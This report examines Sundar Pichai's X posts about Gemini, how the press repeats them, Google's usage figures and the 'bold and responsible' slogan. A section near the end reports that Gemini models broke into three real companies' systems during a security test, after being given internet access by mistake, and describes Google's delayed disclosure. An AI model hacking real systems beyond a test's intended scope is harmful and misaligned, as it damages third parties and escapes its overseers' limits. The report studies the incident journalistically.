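# Sundar Pichai's X account as a channel for Google's AI messaging

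## What is the account, who does it reach and how does the press use it?

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @sundarpichai. Many of his posts are about artificial intelligence, including new versions of Gemini (Google's family of AI models and its chatbot app), figures for how much people and businesses use them, and research results. Some posts are a single word. Journalists often quote his posts, and executives of rival companies sometimes reply publicly, which gives journalists more to write about.

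Pichai also speaks for Google on the company blog, in calls with investors and in interviews, and press reports tend not to distinguish between these sources. A reader checking a quotation therefore first has to find out where he said it.

### Google's other channels

Google publishes the long version of its larger announcements on the company blog. For example, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced the August 2026 reorganisation of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis co-founded the laboratory and is now its chairman.

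Quarterly earnings calls with investors sometimes carry AI news before the blog does. On the call of 22 July 2026, Pichai said that Google had begun its "most ambitious pretraining run yet" for Gemini 4. (Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data.) Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Just Said Something About Google's Gemini 4* (2026) noted that Google had not yet unveiled the model or given a launch date. Pichai has also posted about a call on X. In July 2025 he wrote, "Just got off the earnings call - great quarter", and the marketing trade site PPC Land (2025) ran a story about the post.

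Hassabis has his own X account, @demishassabis, where he has posted about new models and about pacing, the September 2026 proposal that leading AI companies deliberately slow their most advanced work. He was Google DeepMind's chief executive until the reorganisation on 5 August 2026, when he gave up daily management to become its chairman and took a new post as Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over with the title of senior vice president and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

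9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* reports that Kavukcuoglu oversees the Gemini models, the Gemini app and frontier research (work on the most capable systems of the day). Hassabis advises him and works with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would have few direct reports. Hassabis therefore now posts about the next Gemini model as an adviser to the people building it, while Pichai and Kavukcuoglu answer for its schedule.

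How much this changed in practice is disputed. Martin Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news didn't mean much, because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory from day to day. Kavukcuoglu also already had a public role, briefing reporters on Gemini 3 in November 2025, nine months before his promotion. Practice on the blog may have changed slightly. Pichai had written about Gemini 3 there himself, whereas Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced the October 2026 model under his name alone in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. But two launches are too few to establish a pattern, and Pichai still announced Carbon on X. Kavukcuoglu uses X too, and accepted his new job there with a post thanking @sundarpichai. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reproduced the post.

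### Followers, views and subjects

Digg, a site that gathers and ranks online news, profiled the account in June 2026. It counted 7.8 million followers, including prominent AI researchers and executives of rival companies. Their presence probably matters more than the total, because a post that reaches a few hundred researchers and competitors can start a public conversation among people whom reporters already watch.

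The follower total comes only from Digg, and it measures potential audience. Any large account has followers who have stopped using X, and others who don't open the app on the day of a given post. View counts would be a better guide, but the one Digg gives for a recent Pichai announcement, a December 2026 post about a usage milestone for the model Gemini 4 Neon, combines nine posts by several people. Together they had 1.1 million views, and Pichai's post could account for most of those or a modest part. Even if every view was of Pichai's post and came from a different follower, the post had reached at most about one follower in seven when Digg counted.

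Digg also sorted 179 of Pichai's recent posts by subject and by purpose:

| What Digg sorted by | Largest category | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Gemini models, 47.9% | AI research, 23.1% |
| Purpose | "Announcing", 32.9% | "Informing", 28.9% |

It is believable that Google's AI models and research make up about 70% of the classification and that Pichai uses the account mainly to put out news, but the exact percentages are less trustworthy. Digg does not explain its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether a person or a program assigned the labels, or how Digg distinguished "announcing" from "informing". None of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of posts out of 179 (86 posts would be 48.0%, and 85 would be 47.5%), so Digg must have weighted the posts or divided by something other than their number.

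Digg's classification has no category for safety, so it does not show whether Pichai posts about the subject. A post about the safeguards on a new model could be listed under "Gemini models", and one about a method for testing models under "AI research". Finding out would require reading the posts themselves.

### "Geminiii"

Google released Gemini 3 on Tuesday 18 November 2025. Pichai posted one word on X that day, "Geminiii", whose two extra i's make the ending look like the Roman numeral III. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google, replied "Congrats" within the hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted separately, "Congrats to Google on Gemini 3! Looks like a great model."

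This led to many news stories. NDTV's *Google Launches Gemini 3* put both rivals' reactions in its headline. Storyboard18 (2025), an Indian marketing and media outlet, led with Musk and added comments from X users, one of whom thought Musk would eventually have to partner with Google. The American Bazaar quoted a user who called Gemini "so impressive that even competitors are tweeting positively about it". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks Silence On Google's New Gemini 3 AI* described a debate over whether "Congrats" was respect, sarcasm or a dig, which can't be determined from one word. Musk was generous elsewhere that day, though, replying "Nice Work" to Hassabis several times, according to Analytics Insight's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Praise Google's Gemini 3*.

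These stories are vague about how far the exchange spread. Storyboard18 reported "substantial engagement" but gave no number. The stories are even vaguer about who said what, and where. NDTV reported that the launch announcement "came via an X post", meaning "Geminiii", and then described at some length what the model could do "according to Pichai", none of which can have come from a one-word post. The same article ends with Pichai's remark that the AI boom shows signs of "irrationality". He made the remark in a BBC interview, but NDTV says only that he made it "earlier". The article therefore used material from at least two channels but named only X. Storyboard18 was more careful, and attributed the description of the model to "accompanying statements".

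### Musk's later replies

In an earlier exchange, Musk replied "Impressive" to Pichai's July 2025 post about the earnings call, and PPC Land included the reply in its story. Musk has continued to reply to Pichai since.

When Pichai announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for cybersecurity and long software tasks, at the end of October 2026, Musk again wrote "Impressive". Pichai answered with a folded-hands emoji. The Brazilian site TecStudio published *Google mostra números de segurança do Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) about ten and a half hours after Google's blog post, with a headline that ends, in translation, "and even Elon Musk praises it". Indian outlets covered the exchange in several languages, including Marathi (Pudhari News' *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and Hindi (Jagran's report on the Carbon launch, 2026). NDTV's *Elon Musk's One-Word Response to Sundar Pichai's Post On New AI Model* (2026)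 also ran on the website of CINA Radio, a Bollywood music station.

Four weeks later, Pichai shared an update on the next model, Gemini 4 Neon. Hindustan Times' *'Impressive work by Google'* (2026), published on 25 November, treated Musk's reaction as the news. The Indian daily's *Elon Musk praises Google Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), published on 5 December, did the same with the usage milestone. By then, the coverage had a settled pattern in which Pichai posted good news about Gemini, Musk approved in a few words at most, and his approval became the headline.

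### What different reports do with a post

Reaction stories of this kind are especially common in Indian outlets. They provide some information about the industry, namely that the head of a competing company praises Google in public, but almost no evidence about how good a model is. Musk gave no reasons for his praise and described no test. A headline like TecStudio's puts his praise beside Google's own benchmark figures, and a hurried reader may think the praise supports the figures.

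Some of these articles are better than their headlines. Jagran usefully made clear that the performance figures for Carbon were Google's own. But it also said that Musk had written "Impressive" under a Pichai post "in July" without giving a year, so a reader in October 2026 would naturally assume it meant July 2026. The July exchange that PPC Land reported took place in 2025.

Business reporters are more interested in numbers than in replies. PPC Land built its article around Pichai's earnings post and Alphabet's growth over a decade, comparing total revenue of $75 billion in 2015 with a combined annual run rate of $110 billion for YouTube and Google's cloud business at the end of 2024. These figures give readers a sense of scale that "great quarter" doesn't. The growth is large, but the comparison somewhat overstates it because a run rate projects a recent stretch of revenue over a full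 year. In a growing business, that produces a higher figure than actual revenue over the previous twelve months.

News outlets also reuse company figures after they are first announced, including in stories on other subjects. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026), an Indian report on the August reorganisation, mentions that Gemini had passed 950 million monthly users. The figure is only background in a story about who runs Google DeepMind, and readers seldom question background. An outlet that repeats a figure from X, the blog or a memo spreads it further, usually without checking what Google counted.

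Wire reports, which news agencies write for other outlets to reprint, can leave X out. Kenrick Cai's Reuters report on the Gemini 3 launch mentioned neither "Geminiii" nor Musk. Cai credited Pichai's phrase "our most intelligent model" to the company blog, and a remark by Kavukcuoglu and the executives' leaderboard claims to a press briefing. The only statement for which he named no channel was Pichai's point that Google had, for the first time, put a new model into its search engine on the day of release. Cai also added context that Google had no reason to supply on its own channels: investors were watching for signs of an AI bubble, competition had moved from benchmark scores towards products that earn money, and new models were having trouble standing out.

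Even so, Google supplied most of the report's facts about the model. Executives picked the leaderboards on which Gemini 3 came first, and Cai wrote that the model "appears on paper" to keep Google at the front, which suggests he had not tested the claim. The report improves on a reaction story by showing which statements are Google's, so a reader can check them against the blog post.

Reporting that doesn't depend on what Google publishes is different again, as coverage of the August reorganisation shows. Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu all wrote upbeat memos to staff. Pichai's cited "amazing talent, world-class compute" and products that reach more people than any rival's. *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, Cai's Reuters report from the same day, quoted the memos but also reported that the flagship version of the latest Gemini model had missed a planned June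 launch, and that several Gemini leaders were leaving with Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, to found a company. It added that Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the news and that the company did not explain what had prompted the moves or why they came together. Axios reported that some people inside Google blamed the Gemini delay partly on low morale.

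## How does the account announce AI products, and what do its figures show?

On the day of "Geminiii", Pichai also announced Gemini 3 on X in a post that Ganguly quoted at length in *Best model in the world for multimodal understanding*. Pichai called Gemini 3 "the best model in the world for multimodal understanding", meaning that it interprets images, audio and video as well as text. He also called it "our most powerful agentic + vibe coding model yet". In agentic coding, an AI system carries out a programming job over many steps with little supervision, and in vibe coding, a model writes a program that a person describes in ordinary language.

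"Best in the world" compares Gemini 3 with every other company's models, while "our most powerful" compares it only with Google's own earlier models. A company's new flagship is nearly always its most powerful so far. In much of its other launch material, Google also compared Gemini 3 only with its own earlier models. *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025) reported Google's statement that Gemini 3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on every major test of reasoning, a result that doesn't show how it compares with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Google showed reporters leaderboards that included rivals, but Pichai named no test in the passages that Ganguly quoted.

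Pichai then described the benefit to users, writing that Gemini 3 could "bring any idea to life" and that people would get what they needed "with less prompting". Only the second promise could be tested, by counting how many instructions people need to give before they get a usable result, and Pichai offered no count. He was more careful in a BBC interview that Goldman mentions, where he told people not to "blindly trust" AI tools, which he said were "prone to errors".

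In the rest of the post, Pichai directed ordinary users to the Gemini app and to AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, and developers to Google AI Studio and Vertex AI, two services for building software with Google's models. He also tagged @Geminiapp and @GoogleAIStudio, so readers could go straight to those products' accounts. These directions were the most useful part of the announcement and the easiest to check, because anyone could open the app that day. They were probably also what many followers were waiting for. Goldman described weeks of hype and hints on social media before the release, and an early-morning leak of the document listing the model's test results.

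### Carbon, Neon and Gemma

Eleven months later, on 28 October 2026, Google described Gemini 4 Carbon in similar terms. On the company blog, Kavukcuoglu introduced it as "our strongest model", with "state-of-the-art" abilities in cybersecurity and in long tasks. Again, the broad claim compares the model only with Google's own, and the claim to lead the industry covers a narrower field.

Press reports on Pichai's X post about Carbon say little about its wording. Jagran reported that Carbon's success rate at producing secure code on Google's internal tests was more than twice that of the earlier Gemini 4 Argon, but did not say where Google had published this figure. The comparison is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. It could describe a rise from 5% to 11% or from 45% to 91%, and a programmer could rely on the newer model only in the second case. Google also keeps the tests private,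 so outsiders can't repeat them.

Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November, and this time Google's pitch was mainly about value. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, offered "frontier-level intelligence" for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. "Frontier-level" means among the best but not necessarily the best, which seems fair. Constantin (2026), in *3x the speed and 60% of the cost*, reported that Neon ranked third on the main index of Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. Neon also replaced Argon in the Gemini app. Developers pay $3 per million input tokens. A token is the unit of text or other data that a model reads or writes, often a word or part of one.

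The Yemeni outlet Khabar Agency reported a higher rank for Neon in *جوجل تقتحم سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي بنموذج Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), which said the model came first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Both reports can be right, since the two indexes measure different things. But a company can usually find a favorable ranking when it has several to choose from, so there is reason to be wary of any claim to be best "for" something.

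About a week after the launch, Pichai shared the update on demand for Neon that Hindustan Times covered because of Musk's reaction. According to Khabar Agency, Pichai said daily processing on Antigravity, Google's platform for coding with AI agents, had grown 82% compared with the previous model. The comparison could be with the previous model's first week or with the last week before Neon arrived, and some of the growth may have come from developers who were joining Antigravity anyway.

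Gemma 4 belongs to a family of open models, separate from Gemini, that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, in some cases on a phone. For the launch, Pichai shared a post by Hassabis and added that Gemma 4 was "packing an incredible amount of intelligence per parameter". (Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their total is the usual measure of the model's size.) Hassabis called the Gemma 4 models the "best open models in the world for their respective sizes", a comparison that excludes closed models and larger ones.

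For Gemma, Google cited more than 400 million downloads across all generations and over 100,000 variants made by other developers. Downloads are a reasonable sign of interest in an open model, because Google can't see what people do with their copies. But they don't reliably show how many people downloaded it, since one developer may download the same model many times.

### One billion monthly users

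In August 2026 Pichai announced on X that "1B+ people" were using the Gemini app every month. *Sundar Pichai says Google Gemini AI hit 1 billion users* (Sunil, 2026) reproduces the post. Pichai called the app Google's "fastest growing product ever" and its 14th to reach a billion users. He also thanked Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of the app, and his team.

The figure counts monthly active users, the people who used the app at least once in a month. Someone who asked it a single question counts the same as someone who worked with it every day. The figure can't show what people did with the app or whether it helped them, though Pichai wrote that they were using it "to spark new ideas and get things done".

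Sunil made clear that the billion covers only the Gemini app. Google doesn't include AI Mode, which has more than a billion monthly users of its own. The two totals can't be added to get Google's whole AI audience, because many people must use both.

Pichai had given two earlier figures for the app, both on the company blog:

| When | Monthly users of the Gemini app | Where Pichai published the figure |
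|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 650 million | Blog |
| July 2026 | 950 million | Blog |
| August 2026 | More than 1 billion | X |

Goldman reported the first of these, and IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026) reported the second. The app gained about 300 million users in the eight months between them, or roughly 1.2 million a day, and then another 50 million in about three weeks, or around 2.4 million a day. These figures don't establish that the growth rate doubled, because they are round numbers, two of them are minimums, and Google publishes them when it suits the company rather than at regular intervals. If the true July figure was 965 million, most of the apparent acceleration disappears.

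The trend is still impressive, but it's harder to tell how many of these people chose Gemini. Virtually every new Android phone comes with the app, as Sunil noted, and several Android features steer people towards it. Users of Apple devices have to download it themselves, and Woodward said that more than 100 million of the monthly users were on iOS, Apple's phone software. At least a tenth of the total therefore sought out the app. Many Android users surely wanted it too, but the monthly figure doesn't distinguish them from people who pressed a button on a new phone out of curiosity.

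This affects the comparison with ChatGPT, which reached a billion monthly users in June 2026, two months before Gemini. Sunil cited TechCrunch's view that Gemini was now keeping pace, which is right on reach. But unlike Google, OpenAI doesn't make the operating system on most of the world's phones, so ChatGPT's billion probably includes a larger share of people who sought out the product. Both companies also count their own users.

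The number of daily users would be a better measure of habit than the monthly total. IANS, citing Pichai's July blog post, reported that daily users had tripled in a year but did not give the number. Without it, nobody outside Google can work out what share of the billion monthly users opens the app on a typical day.

Google's developer figures can mislead because what they count seems to have changed. In November 2025 Pichai wrote that more than 13 million developers were building with Gemini. In July 2026 he put the number who build with Google's models each month at more than 9 million. The first figure probably included everyone who had ever built something, and the second only those active in a given month. The difference of about 4 million is therefore unlikely to mean that Google lost developers, especially as use of its models was growing fast during those eight months.

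### 100 trillion tokens

The December 2026 milestone measured Neon's use through the API, which lets outside developers' software send requests to the model. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reported that the running total had reached 100 trillion tokens by 4 December. Google also said it had reached that total 50% faster than the previous record.

Neon came out on 18 November, so it took at most 16 days to reach 100 trillion tokens, an average of at least 6.25 trillion a day. If it reached that total in exactly two weeks and the announcement came a little later, the average was about 7.1 trillion. Use normally grows as developers switch to a new model, so daily use was probably below the average at the start and above it by the end.

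"50% faster" is ambiguous. It can mean that Neon worked through the tokens at one and a half times the old speed, or that it needed half the time, and the two readings put the old record at least a week apart:

| Neon's time to 100 trillion | Old record if Neon was 1.5 times as fast | Old record if Neon took half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21 days | 28 days |
| 16 days | 24 days | 32 days |

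Digg correctly objected that the percentages in the announcement had no baselines. Google could have removed the ambiguity by naming the previous record-holder and its time. It does sometimes publish both numbers. When it released Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of its faster and cheaper models, in July, it reported a score of 49% on the coding test DeepSWE, compared with 37% for the previous model. As of 5 December, no reply from Google to Digg's objection and no later figure for Neon had been found.

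Pichai's July blog post provides a partial baseline. Google's APIs were then processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, according to IANS, or about 31.7 trillion a day. At that rate, all of Google's models together would process 100 trillion tokens in a little over three days. Neon's average was roughly a fifth of the July total. Its share of the traffic in December was probably smaller, because the total had been growing quickly. In the three months before the July figure, it had risen by 37.5%, from 16 billion tokens a minute. If it kept growing at that pace until the end of the year, Neon's average would be closer to a tenth of it.

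That growth also makes the record less surprising. Suppose two models each win the same share of Google's API traffic, but the second comes out three months later. With traffic growing by 37.5% a quarter, the second model would process 37.5% more tokens in the same length of time without being any more popular. On the "one and a half times" reading, most of Neon's improvement could come from growth in Google's overall API traffic. How much did depends on when the old record was set, which Google didn't disclose.

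Tokens measure how much work a model processes, which is only loosely related to how many people use it. A single company running coding agents around the clock can use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions. Even a well-known customer may account for very little of the total. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, said that Neon had handled more than 120 billion tokens on its platform within a few days of launch, but 120 billion is only 0.12% of 100 trillion.

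Revenue is also hard to infer. At Neon's list price for input, 100 trillion tokens would bring in $300 million. But as EconoTimes pointed out, the price depends on whether customers send the tokens or the model generates them, and on caching, the reuse of text that the model has already processed. So $300 million is only a rough guide to scale. A low price also encourages use, so a cheap model can process a record number of tokens and still earn less than an expensive one.

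A high total also doesn't show that a model is good, because some models use more tokens than others to do the same job. *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) reports that Google advertised Gemini 3.6 Flash partly on the ground that it produced 17% fewer output tokens than its predecessor. That is an improvement for customers, but it would also have made the model slower to reach a milestone like Neon's. Sustained heavy use is better evidence of quality. Developers can switch models fairly easily, so if they keep using Neon heavily, that suggests many of them find it worth its price. Sixteen days is a short time to judge that, since developers try out any major release.

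Google also said that subscriptions to AI Ultra, its more expensive consumer plan, had more than doubled. This figure is a closer guide to revenue because the plan starts at about $100 a month, but Google again didn't give the original number. At that price, an extra 100,000 subscribers would bring in about $10 million a month, and an extra million would bring in about $100 million.

### The Gemini 3.5 Pro delay

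All these posts were about good news. The summer of 2026, when Google's flagship model was late, is a useful test of how the account handles bad news.

Google announced the Gemini 3.5 series in May at I/O, its annual developer conference. It released the smaller 3.5 Flash that day and said 3.5 Pro would follow in June, but it did not. Search Engine Journal, citing Bloomberg, attributed the delay partly to weak performance in coding. Google had changed the model's training data in late June to fix this, but the results fell short of expectations. Also in June, two of Google's best-known AI researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, left for OpenAI and Anthropic. On 21 July Google released 3.6 Flash and said that 3.5 Pro was still "testing with partners" and would be widely available "as soon as it's ready".

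On the earnings call the next day, an analyst asked Pichai how confident he was that Gemini could stay at the frontier. According to 9to5Google (2026), he said that Google had "had clearly frontier models" and was still at the frontier on "many attributes", but that it needed to improve in some areas, such as coding and agentic coding. He said Google was "very confident of being at the frontier" and wanted to compete "where the frontier will be when Gemini 4 comes out".

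Journalists reported this differently. *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (Stanciuc, 2026) presented it as a denial that Google was falling behind, though it called the admission about coding "unusually candid". Search Engine Journal emphasised that Google would need Gemini 4 to compete. The second reading is closer to what Pichai said. His confidence was largely about a model that Google was still training, and he didn't claim that Google led in coding at the time. In May he had been blunter, telling the podcast *Hard Fork* that Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding because it lacked a developer product that would generate the usage data its competitors were collecting.

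Eight months before the call, Pichai announced Gemini 3 on X as Google's most powerful model yet for agentic coding. That may well have been true, but Google may still have been behind its rivals in agentic coding that day. A reader who followed only the account could not have known whether it was.

No X post by Pichai about the delay or Google's weakness in coding was found for June or July 2026. This is weak evidence that he avoided the subject, because the reports on the delay drew on the call, the podcast and Google's official statements, and reporters who can quote a long spoken answer have little need for a short post. He may have posted something that none of them used, which only the account's posts from those weeks could confirm or rule out.

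Pichai will probably share less bad news on X than on an earnings call, however, because on X he chooses the subject and can ignore replies. He made his admission about coding because an analyst asked him a direct question in front of investors. When he announced the billion users on X three weeks later, Sunil, not Pichai, reminded readers that 3.5 Pro had been late.

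## What does "bold and responsible" mean, and how has it held up?

Since 2023, Pichai and other Google executives have regularly called the company's approach to AI "bold and responsible", meaning that it pursues AI's benefits ambitiously while managing the harms. Few people would object to that aim, but it is hard to follow when a product is ready to sell but might be dangerous, or when a rival is ahead. Three events of 2026 give some idea of what Google does in those situations.

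### The 2023 letter and the "natural tension"

The phrase goes back to Google's *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, a letter from January 2023. Pichai signed it with Hassabis, Jeff Dean, Marian Croak, the vice president for responsible AI, and James Manyika, who had joined the year before as head of technology and society. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and Google did not yet have a chatbot on the market. The five wrote that Google was developing AI "boldly and responsibly". (The copy on Google's website links to a document from February 2025, so the company has revised the letter since, and some of the wording may be newer than 2023.)

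The letter is more specific than the slogan. Its signatories listed ways AI can do harm, including when a company deploys it "too early or with insufficient testing" and when it worsens cybersecurity risks. They also wrote that Google's 2018 AI Principles put safety and the avoidance of harm "above business considerations". Taken literally, that would oblige Google to hold back a profitable product that wasn't safe. But they also wanted to work in ways that "help shape but don't slow down innovation" that can benefit people. Almost any AI product can benefit somebody, so a manager who wanted to launch on time could find support in the same letter.

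Manyika (2023) admitted a "natural tension" between the two words in *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start*, published on 10 May 2023 during Google's annual developer conference. He argued that Google could only be "truly bold in the long-term" if it was responsible from the beginning. This is plausible over several years, since a company that keeps releasing harmful products will lose its customers' trust and attract regulators. It is less helpful in the week of a launch, when a competitor has just released something better and another month of testing has an obvious disadvantage.

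He gave one example of restraint, Universal Translator, an experimental service that dubbed videos into other languages and matched the speaker's lip movements to the new words. Google built the service but offered it only to authorised partners, because the same technology could produce convincing fakes. It took much the same approach with a far more capable system in 2026.

The slogan commits Google to very little that an outsider could check. It doesn't specify what level of risk would make Google delay a product, or who has the authority to delay one. Google has more specific rules elsewhere. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from 2024, sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could help someone do severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses a model against such levels for chemical,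 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and covers external safety testing. These documents are the best starting point for finding out what could delay a Gemini model.

### The critics and Google's reply

Google repeated the phrase often in its first months. Gerrit De Vynck, who profiled Manyika for The Washington Post in the summer of 2023, wrote that it had turned up in every executive interview on AI and in the company's quarterly financial reports. The radio programme Marketplace used it in the title *Google's "bold and responsible" approach to AI* (2023). De Vynck called it a replacement of sorts for "don't be evil", the motto that Google removed from the preamble of its code of conduct in 2018. The old motto was also vague, but it was a prohibition, so an employee could use it to argue against a product. With "bold and responsible", people on either side of that argument can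 cite one of the two words.

The critics De Vynck quoted thought that Google was already favouring boldness over responsibility. Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI, said that Google's products were "already causing harm", and named Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. She said that big technology companies were calling for regulation while "quickly shipping products with little to no oversight". A Washington Post investigation provided some evidence for this. It had found that several chatbots, including Bard, recommended dangerously low-calorie diets, cigarettes and tapeworms as ways to lose weight.

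Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher who had spent time at Google as a visitor, told De Vynck that the phrase "just sounds like a slogan". Margaret Mitchell criticized the company more than the phrase, saying it had "lost a lot of the benefit of the doubt". Google had fired both Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who had written a paper together on racism and sexism in AI systems, so Mitchell may not be neutral. But her point matters more for a promise like this one than it would for a precise rule, because if Google alone decides when a product is responsible enough, people can rely on the promise only as much as they trust Google.

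Manyika replied that Google released products only when they were ready. He said Bard first ran on an older model that had gone through more training and adjustment, although Google had a more powerful one. This is the best evidence on Google's side from that period, because it describes Google giving up quality for reliability. But it only covers the choice of model. According to De Vynck, Google rushed to launch Bard to catch up with ChatGPT, and months later was still calling it an "experiment" because it often made things up.

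Manyika also said that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up" and that to him it meant doing useful things for everybody. That definition leaves hardly any tension to manage, which is odd given what he had written in May. Futurism called another remark in the interview, his admission that "bad things could happen", convenient and meaningless. That seems harsh, since he had recently signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which was probably inconvenient for a Google executive.

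### Pichai's use of the phrase in 2026

Three years later, Pichai was still using the slogan. On 19 February 2026, he told world leaders at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that "we must pursue it boldly, approach it responsibly" and work together. The transcript on Google's blog, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (2026), has one section on being bold and another on being responsible. In the first, he discussed AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and AI weather forecasts that the Indian government had sent to millions of farmers.

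Under "responsible" he talked about making sure everyone has access to AI. That meant investing in data centres and undersea cables, preparing workers for changes in their jobs, and providing SynthID, a Google tool that helps people check whether content is authentic. He didn't mention testing a model before release or holding one back. He brought up "addressing key risks" later, as part of what governments should do.

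Much of what Pichai called responsible would also make Google bigger. It can still be sincere, because people without a connection can't use AI, and access was a natural subject for a summit in India. But if this is what responsible means, a company never has to choose between being bold and being responsible, since building more data centres counts as both.

In April Pichai applied the phrase to the United States. Business Today's *Sundar Pichai's AI warning* (2026) quotes him as saying that America should take the lead in AI again and develop it "boldly and responsibly so every American benefits". The Indian magazine attributes the remark to an interview with the television programme *60 Minutes*. Some of the other quotations closely resemble his Delhi speech, including the claim that the world is on the cusp of "hyper-progress" and a story about his father's first ride in a self-driving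 car, so he was probably drawing on prepared material. Here, too, "responsibly" is mainly about who benefits, but the meaning of "bold" has shifted slightly towards speed, because he links it to America taking the lead.

None of these statements was a post on X. The passages journalists quoted from Pichai's posts about Gemini 3, Gemma 4 and the billion users don't contain "bold and responsible" either, though he may well have used it in posts they didn't cover. It would make sense for him to use the phrase mostly in speeches and interviews, since he has less need of it in a short post announcing a model.

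### The Gemini break-ins

In May 2026, Gemini models broke into the systems of three real companies during a security test. Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models, was running a hacking exercise against a fictional company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and that the model had internet access that Irregular had not meant to give it. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in September, and Google confirmed it on the 18th.

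The accident alone is weak evidence against Google. A responsible developer ought to test what its models can do before releasing them, and Irregular's tests had led to similar breaches with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that it reportedly retrieved no information, and blames human error. Some of that error may have been the developers'. A source told Axios that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards for such tests.

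How Google disclosed the break-ins is a better test of the slogan. Irregular said that in late July it notified the companies whose models were involved. OpenAI and Anthropic made their incidents public during the summer. Google was one of the last large developers to do so, more than six weeks after Irregular's notice and only once a newspaper had the story. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months". The public did wait about four months, but by Irregular's dates, Google had known for less than two, unless it had noticed something earlier in its own records.

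Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Telling the victims before the public is good practice, since they most needed to know, but it doesn't explain why Google then said nothing publicly while competitors were describing the same kind of accident at the same firm. In the 2023 letter, Google promised "transparency on learnings" from reviews of its AI work but set no deadline, so it could wait until a newspaper contacted it without breaking that promise.

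Adkins, a natural choice as a security executive, gave the company's statement to the press. Her statement doesn't indicate whether Pichai also commented.

### The call for pacing

On Saturday, 12 September, six days before Google confirmed the break-ins, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies needed to pace their most advanced work. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk and Altman agreed with him on X within two and a half hours. Hassabis followed at 7 p.m. Eastern time, writing that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed work.

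Berkowitz treated this as Google's endorsement, which made Google the last of the four biggest AI laboratories to support a slower pace that day. The endorsement was fairly cautious, since Hassabis had given up daily management of Google DeepMind five weeks earlier and his post named nothing that Google would do differently. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Earlier in the year, Hassabis had proposed a standards body, probably funded by industry, that would develop tests for the most advanced models in areas relevant to national security. Such a body could find out that a model is dangerous, but whether it could make anyone slow down would depend on its powers.

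Even so, supporting pacing goes further than the slogan, because it means accepting that a company's own good judgement may not be enough. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. A company that promises to be responsible on its own is still under that pressure.

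Berkowitz's article doesn't mention Pichai. Berkowitz was reconstructing a single day, and Hassabis may have been posting on behalf of the whole company, so the omission reveals little about what Pichai thought or whether he said anything. Pichai's nearest known statement, spoken rather than posted on X, came at the White House on 29 September, when he and other technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

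The accord commits the companies to "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check that they work, and a board committee at each company to review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (IANS, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally enforceable standards or regulator. Pichai said that "we have to make sure we are addressing the risks", and compared the new processes to large corporations' financial controls.

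A financial auditor can catch a company that breaks its accounting rules, but doesn't tell it how much to invest or how fast to grow. Similarly, an AI auditor under the accord could improve on "bold and responsible" by checking whether Google follows its own safety procedures, without any say over the pace of its research.

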